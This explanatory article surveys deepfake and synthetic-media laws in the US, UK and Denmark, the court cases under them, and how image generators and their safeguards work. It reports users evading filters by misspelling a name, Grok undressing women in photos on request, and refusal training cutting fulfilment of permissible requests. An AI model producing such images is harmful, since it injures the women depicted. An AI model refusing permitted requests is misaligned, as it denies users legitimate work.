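# What deepfake and synthetic-media laws cover, and which controls on AI development they leave out

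## How synthetic media are made and where a law can take hold

Synthetic media are images, audio, video and text that an AI system generates or substantially alters. A deepfake is a piece of synthetic media that shows a real person, place or event and could pass for a genuine recording. The word appeared in 2017 for videos that put famous women's faces onto the bodies of pornographic actors, and it now also covers still pictures and cloned voices. *Deepfake Defences* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, sorts harmful deepfakes by whether their purpose is to demean a person, defraud or spread disinformation. Much synthetic media has none of these purposes, and ordinary uses range from film post-production to restoring the voices of patients who lost them to disease. People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models alone, according to a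 company figure that The Next Web reported in September 2026.

A law against harmful synthetic media has to bind someone, and many people contribute to a fake before anyone sees it. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) mapped eleven categories of technology behind AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude pictures of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. Of the 63 US state laws on such imagery that they read, only five explicitly target technology actors. The vast majority target the individuals who create, solicit or share the pictures.

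For example, a man wants a fake nude picture of a female coworker and has a few photographs that she posted online. The table lists the stages from the generator's training data to the feed where her colleagues come across the picture, who controls each stage, and the kind of duty a legislature could place on them.

| Stage | Who controls it | Duty a law could impose |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Dataset compilers, model developer | Remove illegal and sexual images |
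| Training | Model developer | Test the model, document it, build in safeguards |
| Adapting the model | Anyone who fine-tunes it | Make no variant meant for sexual fakes of real people |
| Release | Developer, app maker, model-hosting site, cloud company | Offer no generator without safeguards; take down abusive variants |
| Prompt and output | The user; the operator of a hosted service | For the user, a criminal offence of creation; for the operator, to block the request and mark the file |
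| Spread | The user; social platforms, search engines, app stores, payment companies | For the user, an offence of sharing; for the companies, to remove, label, delist or refuse payment |

In *Combatting deepfakes*, Miotti and Wasil (2024) proposed on behalf of the campaign group ControlAI that everyone in the chain should be liable, from model developers to the people who make the fakes.

### Training a generator

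Image generators are trained on other people's pictures, usually with captions, which dataset compilers gather from the web in enormous numbers. The training images affect what a model can produce. The developers of DeepNude, a 2019 "undressing" app, trained it only on images of women, and it could not produce images of men. LAION-5B, the web collection used to train the first Stable Diffusion models, contained pornography and child sexual abuse material.

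Most of the image generators that followed are diffusion models, and Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, derive the method from first principles. The developer takes a real picture, which to a computer is a long list of numbers $x_0$, and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\varepsilon$$

The quantity $\bar{\alpha}_t$ starts near 1, where the picture is almost clean, and falls towards 0, where only noise remains. At 0.25, the mixture is 0.5 times the original picture plus about 0.87 times the noise. The network receives the mixture and its stage, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and true noise. A network that can predict the noise in millions of pictures has in effect learned what pictures look like, because otherwise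 it could not separate the noise from the image.

Generation runs the other way. The software starts from pure noise, asks the network for its estimate, subtracts part of it, and repeats until a clean image is left. There was never an original underneath. To make the image match a prompt, the software takes two estimates at each step, one with the text and one without, and moves along the difference between them:

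$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \hat{\varepsilon}_{\text{without}} + \lambda\,(\hat{\varepsilon}_{\text{with}} - \hat{\varepsilon}_{\text{without}})$$

A larger $\lambda$ ties the image more tightly to the words. Stable Diffusion carries out these steps on a compressed version of the picture, which takes much less computation. Many recent image and video models use a related method called flow matching. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) explains that this method draws a straight line from noise to picture and trains the network to predict the line's direction. In video, each frame must also be consistent with the frames next to it. Voice-cloning systems instead separate what a person says from how that person sounds, then generate new words in that person's voice.

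This procedure is the same for a nude as for a landscape. The difference comes from the data, later adjustments to the model and the user's request, so a legislature that wants to stop the man in the example has to address those factors.

### Teaching it one face

The base model has probably never learned what the woman looks like. Fine-tuning, a short second round of training on a small set of images, can teach it. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) showed that three to five photographs of one subject can be enough. They paired the photographs with a caption containing a rare string of characters, in the form "a [V] dog", and trained the model until it associated the string with that particular dog. To stop the model from forgetting other dogs, they also trained it on pictures of ordinary dogs that the model itself had generated. The process took about five minutes on one data-centre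 chip. Their thirty test subjects were objects and pets, but users soon applied the technique to people.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, takes less computing power than retraining a whole model. It leaves the original model unchanged and trains small add-on matrices beside it. A 1,000-by-1,000 layer has a million parameters, but an adapter for it may need only 16,000, so people can share the adapter as a small file and attach it to the base model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable variants meant to depict identifiable people, most of them on the model-sharing site Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads since late 2022. Making one took as few as 20 images and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. Of the 2,000 variants the study examined closely, 96% depicted women.

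Whoever trains such an adapter is an obvious person for a law to bind, but the man may not need one. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift to general-purpose models that can imitate a target with few examples or none. In December 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, told it to undress the women and girls in photographs, and nobody had to fine-tune anything for it to comply. Grok produced more than 6,700 images an hour, according to Ding and colleagues.

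### Release and safeguards

A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let people use it through a website or app, or it can publish the weights, the trained parameters, for anyone to download and run. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) divides a provider's conduct into four steps, which are development, publication, download and generation. With a standalone download, the developer's control ends at publication, so it cannot see what users ask for, store their requests or cut them off. Other companies may still be able to act, because most people who want a fake use an app that someone else runs. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 "nudifier" websites, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them and that 53 used Google's sign-in.

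On a hosted service the safeguards come in layers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, sets out a typical arrangement:

1. The developer filters the training data.
2. A language model checks each request and refuses those that break the rules.
3. A second model inspects the prompt and any uploaded photograph before generation starts.
4. The same monitor inspects the finished picture before the user sees it.

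Images that pass the filters carry provenance metadata (a signed record of their origin) and an invisible watermark. OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. In the sexual category, the main model returned a harmless picture 10.4% of the time, the filters blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% got through. Because the prompts were adversarial, the 0.52% figure doesn't show how often such images get through in ordinary use. The rate could also be higher than 0.52%, because people keep looking for new wordings. Ofcom recounts how users got past Microsoft's filters by misspelling Taylor Swift's name.

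Developers can also train a model to decline requests itself, but this training also makes it decline some permissible requests. OpenAI tested this with the image generator that it built into its GPT-4o chat model in 2025. On prompts from outside testers, adding the chat model's refusals to the filters raised the share of safe results from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the share of permissible requests fulfilled from 94.1% to 85.6%.

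Prompt and output filters are separate from the model, so a person who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Cleaning the training data is harder to undo because it changes the weights themselves. Stable Diffusion provides something close to a natural experiment. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) counted the variants on Civitai tagged for sexual or otherwise explicit content. They found 37,075 built on version 1, which Stability AI had trained on barely filtered web data, and 186 built on version 2, for which the company had removed adult images. Stability AI appears to have resumed training on such images for its next model, SDXL, which had 19,015 tagged variants.

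The comparison is imperfect because version 2 differed in other ways, and users also complained that it was poor at celebrities and artists. A determined user can also train a filtered model on the material that was removed. Filtering can also be more or less thorough. Alibaba reported filtering the data for its open video model Wan 2.1, yet Kamachee and colleagues found the Wan family disproportionately popular for sexual video. A statute that only required developers to filter their data would leave a regulator or a court with the difficult task of deciding how well they must do it.

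### What counts as a deepfake

These duties apply only to fakes that meet the relevant definition. The EU's AI Act defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content that AI has generated or manipulated, that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events, and that would falsely appear authentic. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate visual depiction of an identifiable individual that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one, whether it was made with AI or ordinary editing software. Ofcom's working definition, which has no statutory force, is the loosest and covers audio-visual content made or altered with AI that misrepresents someone or something.

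Ofcom mentions a Chinese state-backed group that generated fictional newsreaders to make claims about a candidate in Taiwan. Ofcom's definition easily covers these newsreaders, but the American one does not, because nobody is identifiable and nothing is intimate. Whether the AI Act covers them is arguable. An invented presenter resembles no existing person, but a lawyer might say that the broadcast resembles an existing event or entity.

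If the fake of the man's colleague is realistic, it falls under all three definitions. If he has the software redraw it as an obvious cartoon, it no longer meets the EU and US definitions, which both depend on whether the picture could pass as real. The cartoon could still do harm. Ofcom notes that a sexual fake can damage a woman's reputation and well-being even when every viewer knows it is false.

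### Output, product and capability

Laws on synthetic media also differ in what they regulate. Some regulate the output, meaning the picture itself and what people do with it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act forbids sharing the woman's picture and gives platforms 48 hours to remove it once she reports it, whatever tool the man used to make it. The UK's Online Safety Act also targets the output, but as *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) points out, it relies on a regulator to enforce platforms' duties over content that is already criminal.

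Other laws regulate products, meaning tools or services that someone offers. A Minnesota law of May 2026 bars website and app owners from letting users "nudify" images with them. Tennessee targets tools designed for the purpose, while Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that someone has used for a deepfake, if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. Ding and colleagues note that an unused, purpose-built nudifier could fall within the Tennessee law and outside the Arkansas one. The reverse is probably true of a general-purpose generator, which could fall within the Arkansas law and outside the Tennessee one.

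A law could also apply to a model's capabilities, even if nobody has misused the model and no harmful picture exists. OpenAI's tests give an idea of what a regulator would measure. Image generators now draw on broad knowledge; the one inside GPT-4o "can use everything it knows", according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). So for Images 2.5, the company had its models write answers to biology and cybersecurity questions inside a picture, and graded the answers. Neither of the two models it tested reached the level that OpenAI classes as high risk.

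Laws on outputs and products would cover DeepNude, a small, single-purpose program, but a rule for highly capable models would not. If a company trained a model far more powerful than anything on sale and used it only for its own research, laws on outputs and products would not apply, because the company would have made no fake of anyone and offered the public nothing. A duty to release generators only with safeguards can affect training, because a developer may have to clean its data to comply, but it does not apply to a model that stays in-house.

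Rules for that company would be development controls, which apply while a developer trains, tests, stores or internally uses a model, whether or not the model is ever released. A government could require notice or a licence before a large training run, usually defined by the amount of computation it uses. It could require tests for dangerous abilities at set points during training and have outsiders check the results. It could also set security standards to prevent theft of the weights, limit the work a company gives an unreleased model, and require prompt reports when something goes wrong. The strongest control is the power to order a developer to stop training.

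## Laws on sexual images, likeness and removal by platforms

Laws on sexual images are the most widespread laws regulating outputs. They punish people who share such images and, in some places, people who make them. A recent US law also requires platforms to remove the images. A separate group of bills would give everyone a right over their own face and voice, similar to an author's right over a book. The table covers the main laws and bills of both kinds.

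| Law or bill | Status | Whom it binds | Duty on a model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | In force | People who publish intimate images or threaten to; platforms that host users' content | None |
| US state laws on sexual deepfakes | In force in 48 states | Mainly people who make, solicit or share the images | None in most states; a few laws reach tools or their developers |
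| DEFIANCE Act (US bill) | Passed the Senate in January 2026 | People who make, solicit or share sexual fakes | None |
| NO FAKES Act (US bill) | Passed a Senate committee in June 2026 | People and companies that make or distribute replicas; platforms | Only for products designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas |
| Creation offence (England and Wales) | In force since February 2026 | People who make a sexual fake or ask for one | None |
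| Likeness bill (Denmark) | Before parliament since October 2026 | People who share realistic imitations; platforms, through EU law | None |

### Sharing a fake and making one

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers real intimate pictures as well as fakes, and its criminal part took effect when President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. To convict someone over a fake of an adult, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knowingly published it online. They also have to prove that:

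- the person in the picture did not consent to its publication;
- that person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern; and
- the defendant intended harm, or the publication caused psychological, financial, reputational or other harm.

For a real picture, prosecutors must show that the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when the picture was made. They don't have to prove lack of consent as such. The privacy test would make little sense for a fabricated scene. Agreeing to have a picture made, or sending it to somebody, doesn't count as consent to its publication.

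When the person depicted is under 18, the offence does not depend on consent, public concern or actual harm. Prosecutors need only show that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. The Act leaves material that already counts as child pornography to older federal laws, which carry much longer sentences. It also exempts good-faith disclosures to the police, in court proceedings and for medical, scientific or educational purposes.

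The Congressional Research Service counts seven offences in the Act. Four cover publishing an image, real or fake, and carry up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. The other three cover threats to publish. The maximum sentences are the same for threats involving real images, but fall to 18 months for an adult victim and 30 months for a minor if the image is fake. A court that convicts someone of publishing must also order restitution to the victim and confiscate any proceeds and any property the offender used in the crime.

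If the man in the earlier example posts the fake of his coworker on a website, he has probably committed the offence, because the posting is likely to harm her whatever he intended. Sending it to one friend is less clearly an offence, because the Act doesn't define "publish". If he makes the picture and keeps it to himself, he has committed no offence under the Act, which punishes only publication and threats. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, mistakenly lists creation among the new federal crimes.

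In England and Wales, it has been an offence since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, to intentionally create a fake intimate image of an adult who does not consent, unless the maker reasonably believes that the adult does. Asking someone else to create one is also an offence. Prosecutors don't have to show that the maker wanted to cause distress or planned to share the image. The man would be liable as soon as the software produced the picture, although the police would rarely learn of a picture that never left his phone.

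Neither country's offence is likely to apply to the company that trained the model. A developer does not publish a fake of anyone by releasing a general-purpose generator, and in English law the person who intentionally creates the image is most naturally the user who asked for it. The American Act also extends an existing defence to companies that only provide access or a connection to a network they don't control.

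### The 48-hour removal duty

Since 19 May 2026 the TAKE IT DOWN Act has also required websites and apps to remove intimate images on request. It applies to services open to the public that mainly provide a forum for user content, and to any site that publishes or hosts non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of its business. It excludes email, broadband providers and most sites whose owners choose the content, such as a newspaper with a comments section. It doesn't exclude private messages, and its definition of user content includes them.

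The person in the picture, or someone acting for her, has to send a written request containing:

1. a physical or electronic signature;
2. enough information for the platform to find the picture;
3. a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is non-consensual, with any relevant details; and
4. her contact details.

The platform must then remove the picture as soon as possible, and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". A cropped or recoloured version is arguably not identical, so the victim may have to report it separately. The Act doesn't require platforms to screen new uploads for pictures they have already removed.

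The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the duty. For this purpose, Congress extended the FTC's power to non-profit organisations, which are normally outside its authority. A platform that fails to comply reasonably is treated as having committed an unfair or deceptive business practice. The FTC puts the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per violation.

When enforcement began, the FTC (2026) announced that its chairman had written the week before the deadline to remind 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit, Discord and X, of their obligations. The agency also opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or provide no way to make them. On 20 May it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools. The FTC does not appear to have sued anyone under the Act so far. In September 2026, *How to report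 a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still explaining to victims how to complain to the agency once the 48 hours had run out.

The FTC's letters to nudifiers are the closest the Act has come to covering the companies that make fakes possible. In its template letter, the FTC tells each recipient that staff have reason to believe it is a covered platform and has not complied. A company could dispute this if its software gives each picture only to the customer who ordered it and keeps no public gallery. Even if the FTC is right, a nudifier could meet the removal duty fairly easily by adding a request form and deleting pictures within 48 hours of a complaint. It could then go on undressing women in photographs, because the Act does not forbid the tool. A general-purpose image generator with no public feed fits the definition of a covered platform even less well.

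### Prosecutions and a seizure

The first conviction came in April 2026, when James Strahler, a 37-year-old Ohio man, pleaded guilty. Representative María Elvira Salazar's office said in a statement that he had used more than 100 AI models to make sexual images of women and minors as part of a long harassment campaign. He had dated several of his victims. *Fake Images and Real Victims*, Beck's July 2026 review of the first cases for the newsletter Court Watch, reports that he sent women AI-generated pictures of themselves in incestuous scenes and threatened to send the fakes to their families unless they gave him real nudes. The local police had already arrested him, and a court had ordered him to stay away from one of the women. Three months later, one of her coworkers began to receive the images.

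In September 2026 a court sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The TAKE IT DOWN Act accounts for only a small part of that sentence, because his charge under it, which concerned fakes of adults, has a maximum of two years. He also pleaded guilty to two counts of cyberstalking and to producing child abuse material, so prosecutors could have secured a long prison sentence without the Act.

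The two cases that followed test the Act more directly because the defendants, unlike Strahler, had apparently not threatened anyone. Prosecutors in New York charged the two men in May 2026. According to *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, a press release from the US Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, one had posted at least 360 albums depicting about 90 women, and the other about 113 albums depicting about 50. Many of the women were famous, but Beck reports that one album started from graduation pictures in a high school yearbook. These are allegations, and each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted.

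In June 2026 federal agents also used the Act to seize CFAKE.com and a sister domain, which carried hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images of well-known women. *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, from the US Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey, describes this as the first domain seizure under the Act. Italian police had alerted the Americans, and French police arrested a man in Nice. Seizing a site like this removes far more images than prosecuting one uploader, though its owners can try to reopen it under another name.

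Senator Ted Cruz, who wrote the Act with Senator Amy Klobuchar, welcomed the Ohio conviction in *Cruz, Klobuchar TAKE IT DOWN Act Leads to Conviction*, a Senate Commerce Committee release. He said predators would now face criminal consequences and large technology companies could no longer ignore the problem. The conviction supports only his point about predators. Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms installed on his phone, but the three federal cases Beck found were all against people who posted images, not companies that supplied the tools.

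### Whether platforms will remove too much

The Act passed the Senate by unanimous consent after Senator Cory Booker held it up for a time over vague wording and potentially excessive criminal penalties. Several civil-liberties groups shared his doubts. Most of the lasting criticism concerns the removal duty, which critics expect will make platforms delete lawful material.

The incentives do favour removal. A platform that ignores a valid request risks a penalty of up to $53,088, while the Act protects it from any claim over a picture it removes in good faith and with apparent cause, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. If a moderator thought a complaint had only a 5% chance of being justified, and the FTC penalised every wrong refusal at the maximum rate, leaving the picture up would have an expected cost of about $2,650 and taking it down would cost almost nothing. The real figure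 is much lower because the FTC will miss most refusals, but removal is still the safer choice. The Act sets no penalty for a false request and gives the person who posted the picture no procedure for challenging its removal.

The removal duty also covers more than the criminal offence does, as the post on Goldman's blog points out. The offence excludes pictures that show a matter of public concern, and the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that courts generally give more protection to speech on such matters. The removal duty has no such exclusion. If a newspaper posted a genuine, compromising photograph of a senator to a social network, it could argue that it had committed no crime, but the platform might still have to delete the photograph.

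When Cruz introduced the bill, his office argued that it was narrow enough not to affect lawful speech, because it covers a fake only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture. This argument is reasonable for the criminal offence, which would not cover an obvious caricature, but weaker for the removal duty, because that part of the Act refers to intimate depictions in general and does not repeat the test. A platform that receives a complaint about a crude sexual cartoon of a politician would have two days to decide whether the duty covers it. Trump added to the critics' concern in March 2025, when he told Congress that he planned to use the law for himself.

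A challenge could also rely on Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. A law review note, Greeno (2025), concludes that Section 230 does not bar enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, although enforcement would conflict with some of the policies behind Section 230. A constitutional challenge seems more promising, particularly from a platform that the FTC had penalised for leaving newsworthy material up. The FTC has yet to bring such a case, so the courts have had little chance to rule on the question.

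### State laws and the right to sue

The states acted before Congress did. Ballotpedia, which tracks American politics and legislation, counted 48 states with laws on sexually explicit deepfakes in August 2026. Federal prosecutors will not take on every case of a teenager who fakes a picture of a classmate, so local police and prosecutors must handle many of them under state law. Ding and colleagues found that most of these state laws apply only to individuals.

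Minnesota is one of the few states to target the technology itself, with a ban on nudification tools that xAI sued to block in July 2026. Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, has no sympathy for nudify apps or Grok, but in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) he called the law "ridiculously overbroad" and expected it to fail. A state that bans tools has to define them narrowly enough to exclude ordinary image editors, which is harder than defining a harmful picture.

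Local officials can also pressure the companies that distribute nudify apps. Beck reports that San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent letters to Apple and Google in July 2026 demanding that they remove 13 of these apps from their stores.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act did not create a civil claim, so victims cannot use it to sue for compensation, as Rosen (2025) notes in a law review note comparing state and federal approaches. A 2022 federal law lets people sue over the disclosure of their intimate images, but whether it covers fakes is unsettled. In most cases, a victim seeking compensation therefore has to rely on state law, which varies.

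The DEFIANCE Act would fill this gap. It would let the person depicted in a sexual fake sue anyone who knowingly shared it, solicited it, or made or kept it intending to share it. A successful claimant could choose a fixed sum of $150,000 instead of proving her losses, or $250,000 if the fake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in January 2026, shortly after the Grok scandal, and sent it to the House of Representatives. The Senate also passed an earlier version in 2024, but the House did not. The bill would help most where the victim knows who made the picture and that person has money. It would give her no claim against the developer of the model.

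### A right over one's face and voice

Singers and actors also worry about cloned voices and invented performances. The NO FAKES Act of 2026 would give every individual the right to authorise the use of their voice or visual likeness in a "digital replica". Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, describes this as a new federal intellectual property right. Someone else could also hold the right, such as an heir or a company with a licence.

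Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a prosecutor has to show that a sexual fake caused harm or that the publisher intended harm, whereas the main question under NO FAKES is whether the person gave permission. A flattering advertisement with a cloned voice would be unlawful without permission, as would a convincing new song in the voice of a singer who never recorded it.

The bill would apply to people and companies that produce or distribute unauthorised replicas, and to platforms that host a replica knowing that the person did not authorise it. According to Music Business Worldwide's *NO FAKES*, an individual would owe damages of $5,000 per work, a company behind a replica $25,000, and an online service that neglected its duties up to $750,000. According to *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a summary by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult entertainment industry's trade association, the procedures required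 of platforms include digital fingerprinting, so that software can recognise a removed item if someone uploads it again. A platform that followed all the procedures would owe at most $25,000 per work. The fingerprinting requirement goes further than the TAKE IT DOWN Act, under which a victim may have to keep reporting the same picture.

NO FAKES could also bind some companies that make generators. The Free Speech Coalition says the products and services it covers include tools designed primarily to make replicas of specific real people without their permission. The *NO FAKES Act section by section* (2024) explains an earlier version, under which a toolmaker could be liable only if its product was primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas, had only limited commercially significant use for anything else, or was marketed for making such replicas. Congress used nearly the same wording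 in 1998 for devices that break copy protection.

A general-purpose image or voice model would normally pass this test because it has many other uses. A small adapter that teaches an open model to draw one actress might not, and whoever distributes it could be liable. The more general a model is, the more easily its developer can show that replicas are not its main purpose, so the provision puts the least pressure on the developers of the most capable models, even if people use those models to make many replicas.

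Satire is harder to protect under a law based on permission, because few politicians would license a parody of themselves. The sponsors of the NO FAKES Act have tried to address this with exemptions. The 2024 version exempted fleeting uses and replicas used in good faith for commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody, unless the replica depicted sexually explicit conduct. In *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a lead sponsor, said a revised version added a counter-notice procedure to protect free speech. The procedure lets people whose posts are removed dispute the complaint, an option the TAKE IT DOWN Act lacks.

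The Free Speech Coalition objects that a counter-notice would need a notarised physical signature, whereas the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law on online copyright, accepts an electronic one. A comedian who posts anonymously would have to identify himself to a notary to get a joke restored. The platform would have to judge whether his parody was genuine, and could be liable for up to $750,000 if it failed to follow the rules. The exemptions make the comedian less likely to lose in court, but many disputes would end long before reaching court.

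The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, but Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that three Republican senators, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, raised concerns about free speech. Cruz wrote the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but that act's ban on sexual fakes is much narrower than a right over every realistic replica. After the vote, a statement from Blackburn's office presented the bill as protection against scammers and online predators.

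Opponents reportedly blocked the bill in the full Senate in November 2026. It would displace future state laws on digital replicas, and it has become a bargaining chip in talks about displacing state AI laws more generally.

Denmark is considering a similar right. Its government published a proposal in 2025 to amend its copyright law, and a bill on faces and voices has been before parliament since October 2026. The 2025 draft would let people object when someone publicly shares a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without their consent. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death, with exceptions for satire and parody. The draft relied largely on existing EU rules to make platforms remove unlawful imitations, and it had no equivalent of the American scale of damages.

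Under the Danish right, as under the American bill, consent would matter more than sexual content or provable harm. But the right would apply only once someone shared an imitation, so it would impose no duty on a company for training a model that can produce one.

### Whether the laws reduce the harm

There is not yet good evidence that these laws have reduced the number of sexual fakes or the harm they do. The platform duty in the United States and the creation offence in England are both less than a year old. Even with more time, researchers would find the effect hard to measure, because much of the abuse happens in private messages and many victims never learn about it. A rise in complaints could mean that abuse had increased or that more women knew where to report it.

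*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* gives little reason to expect a quick decline in this material. One reason is that a removal request can't undo the views a picture has already had. Prosecutors allege that the albums in the larger of the two early New York cases drew millions of views before the arrest. The victim also has to find the picture on every site that carries it before requesting its removal.

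Beck thinks the TAKE IT DOWN Act has been useful against the most prolific offenders and against harassers who carry on after the police have intervened. It is much less clear whether the Act can prevent isolated cases, since an ex-boyfriend or classmate can still find a nudify app advertised on social media. By July 2026 he had found three people charged under the Act. Grok's users made sexualised images far faster than prosecutors brought charges. If a law binds only the people who publish such images, prosecutors have to pursue them one at a time.

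## Election deepfake laws and the limits set by free speech

Deepfakes that damage politicians are harder to ban than sexual deepfakes because American courts protect speech about candidates more strongly than almost any other kind. Federal law does not yet regulate AI-generated campaign ads, as the law firm Wiley noted in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), so states have written their own rules.

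The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election deepfake laws in June 2026. According to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026), 28 of them require a disclosure. In many of these states, a campaign can keep showing a fabricated ad if it carries a warning about AI. The other three, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, prohibit certain election deepfakes even with a warning. Many state laws apply only for a set period before an election, typically 60 to 120 days, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*.

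### A fabricated confession in two states

Suppose a political group makes a video ad in which a candidate for the state legislature appears to admit taking a bribe. His face and voice are convincing, but he never said it.

A Louisiana law of June 2026 requires the group to put a clear warning about AI on the ad if the ad urges people to vote for or against a candidate. With the warning in place, the group can keep running the ad. Voters can learn from the warning how the group made the video, but not whether the candidate took a bribe. If the group omits the warning and the ad damages the candidate's reputation or deceives voters, the maximum penalty is a $2,000 fine and two years in prison. The candidate could also sue for defamation, with or without a warning. The law excludes candidates for federal office, so the group would need no warning if he were running for Congress.

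In Maryland, a warning would not make the ad lawful. Since 1 June 2026, it has been a crime there to knowingly or recklessly make or share a deepfake in order to mislead people about something important, with the intent, for example, to sway someone's vote. The maximum penalty is a $5,000 fine and five years in prison. Prosecutors must also show actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, and the law doesn't define that harm. The confession most obviously harms the candidate, so prosecutors would have to argue that misleading people about him harms the voters themselves, which a court might not accept. A fake that gave the wrong date for the election would be easier to prosecute.

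Minnesota's law fits the confession more closely. According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, the state makes it a crime to knowingly share a deepfake within 90 days of an election with intent to harm a candidate's reputation or influence the result. All three laws target the people behind the ad, and the company whose model cloned the candidate's voice would normally not be liable.

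It is unclear how much the warnings help. The Kansas Press Association's article describes a 2025 study of 7,579 Americans, in which labels on misleading AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the posts. Labels that only identified the content as AI-generated had little effect on people's willingness to share or engage with it. By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI in that year's campaigns, and about 70% had no disclosure. Some of those ads didn't need one, because the count includes non-deceptive uses of AI.

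### How the laws fared in court

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the power of Congress and the states to restrict speech. When a law singles out speech because of its subject or message, courts normally apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. The government has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

| Law | What it covered | Result so far |
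|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election; satire needed a label | Struck down under the First Amendment in August 2025; the order protects only the plaintiffs |
| California AB 2655 | Deceptive election content on large platforms | Struck down under Section 230 in August 2025 |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Deceptive election ads without a disclaimer | Struck down under the First Amendment in January 2026 |
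| Montana SB 25 | Deceptive AI content without a disclosure, within 60 days of an election | Blocked in September 2026 for the plaintiffs only, until the case ends |
| Minnesota's 2023 law | Deepfakes meant to harm a candidate or influence an election, labelled or not | In force; no ruling yet on the First Amendment |

The most detailed ruling is *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. Christopher Kohls had used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a parody of a campaign ad. He, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and another humorist challenged AB 2839, which let anyone who received a deceptive fake sue over it, even if it had not harmed them.

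Judge John Mendez found that California's AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint as well as by subject, because a fake that made a candidate look bad could be illegal while a flattering one was not. He rejected the state's comparison of the law to those on defamation and fraud, which have long been exceptions to the First Amendment. Fraud requires someone to have relied on the lie and suffered an injury, and defamation law lets only the injured person sue, whereas AB 2839 covered fakes that were "reasonably likely" to do harm.

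Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and cited the 2024 robocalls that imitated President Biden and told people in New Hampshire not to vote. The law failed because the state had less restrictive options. It could have limited the ban to fakes that actually interfere with or intimidate voters, or to false statements about when, where and how to vote, or let only the candidates harmed by a fake bring a claim. Mendez also pointed to fact-checking and to existing laws on defamation, privacy and copyright.

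Fact-checking is the least convincing of these alternatives. California's expert said political deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counteract, but Mendez relied on the plaintiffs' evidence about crowdsourced notes on X and about Grok. If the fake confession came out the weekend before the vote, the candidate would lose the election, even though he might win a defamation case a year later.

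AB 2839 allowed satire if it carried a disclaimer, which in many videos would have filled the whole screen. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He applied strict scrutiny to the disclaimer requirement as well as to the ban, so his reasoning also threatens disclosure laws in other states. A short notice on a conventional attack ad would be easier to defend, because it would leave the ad's message intact.

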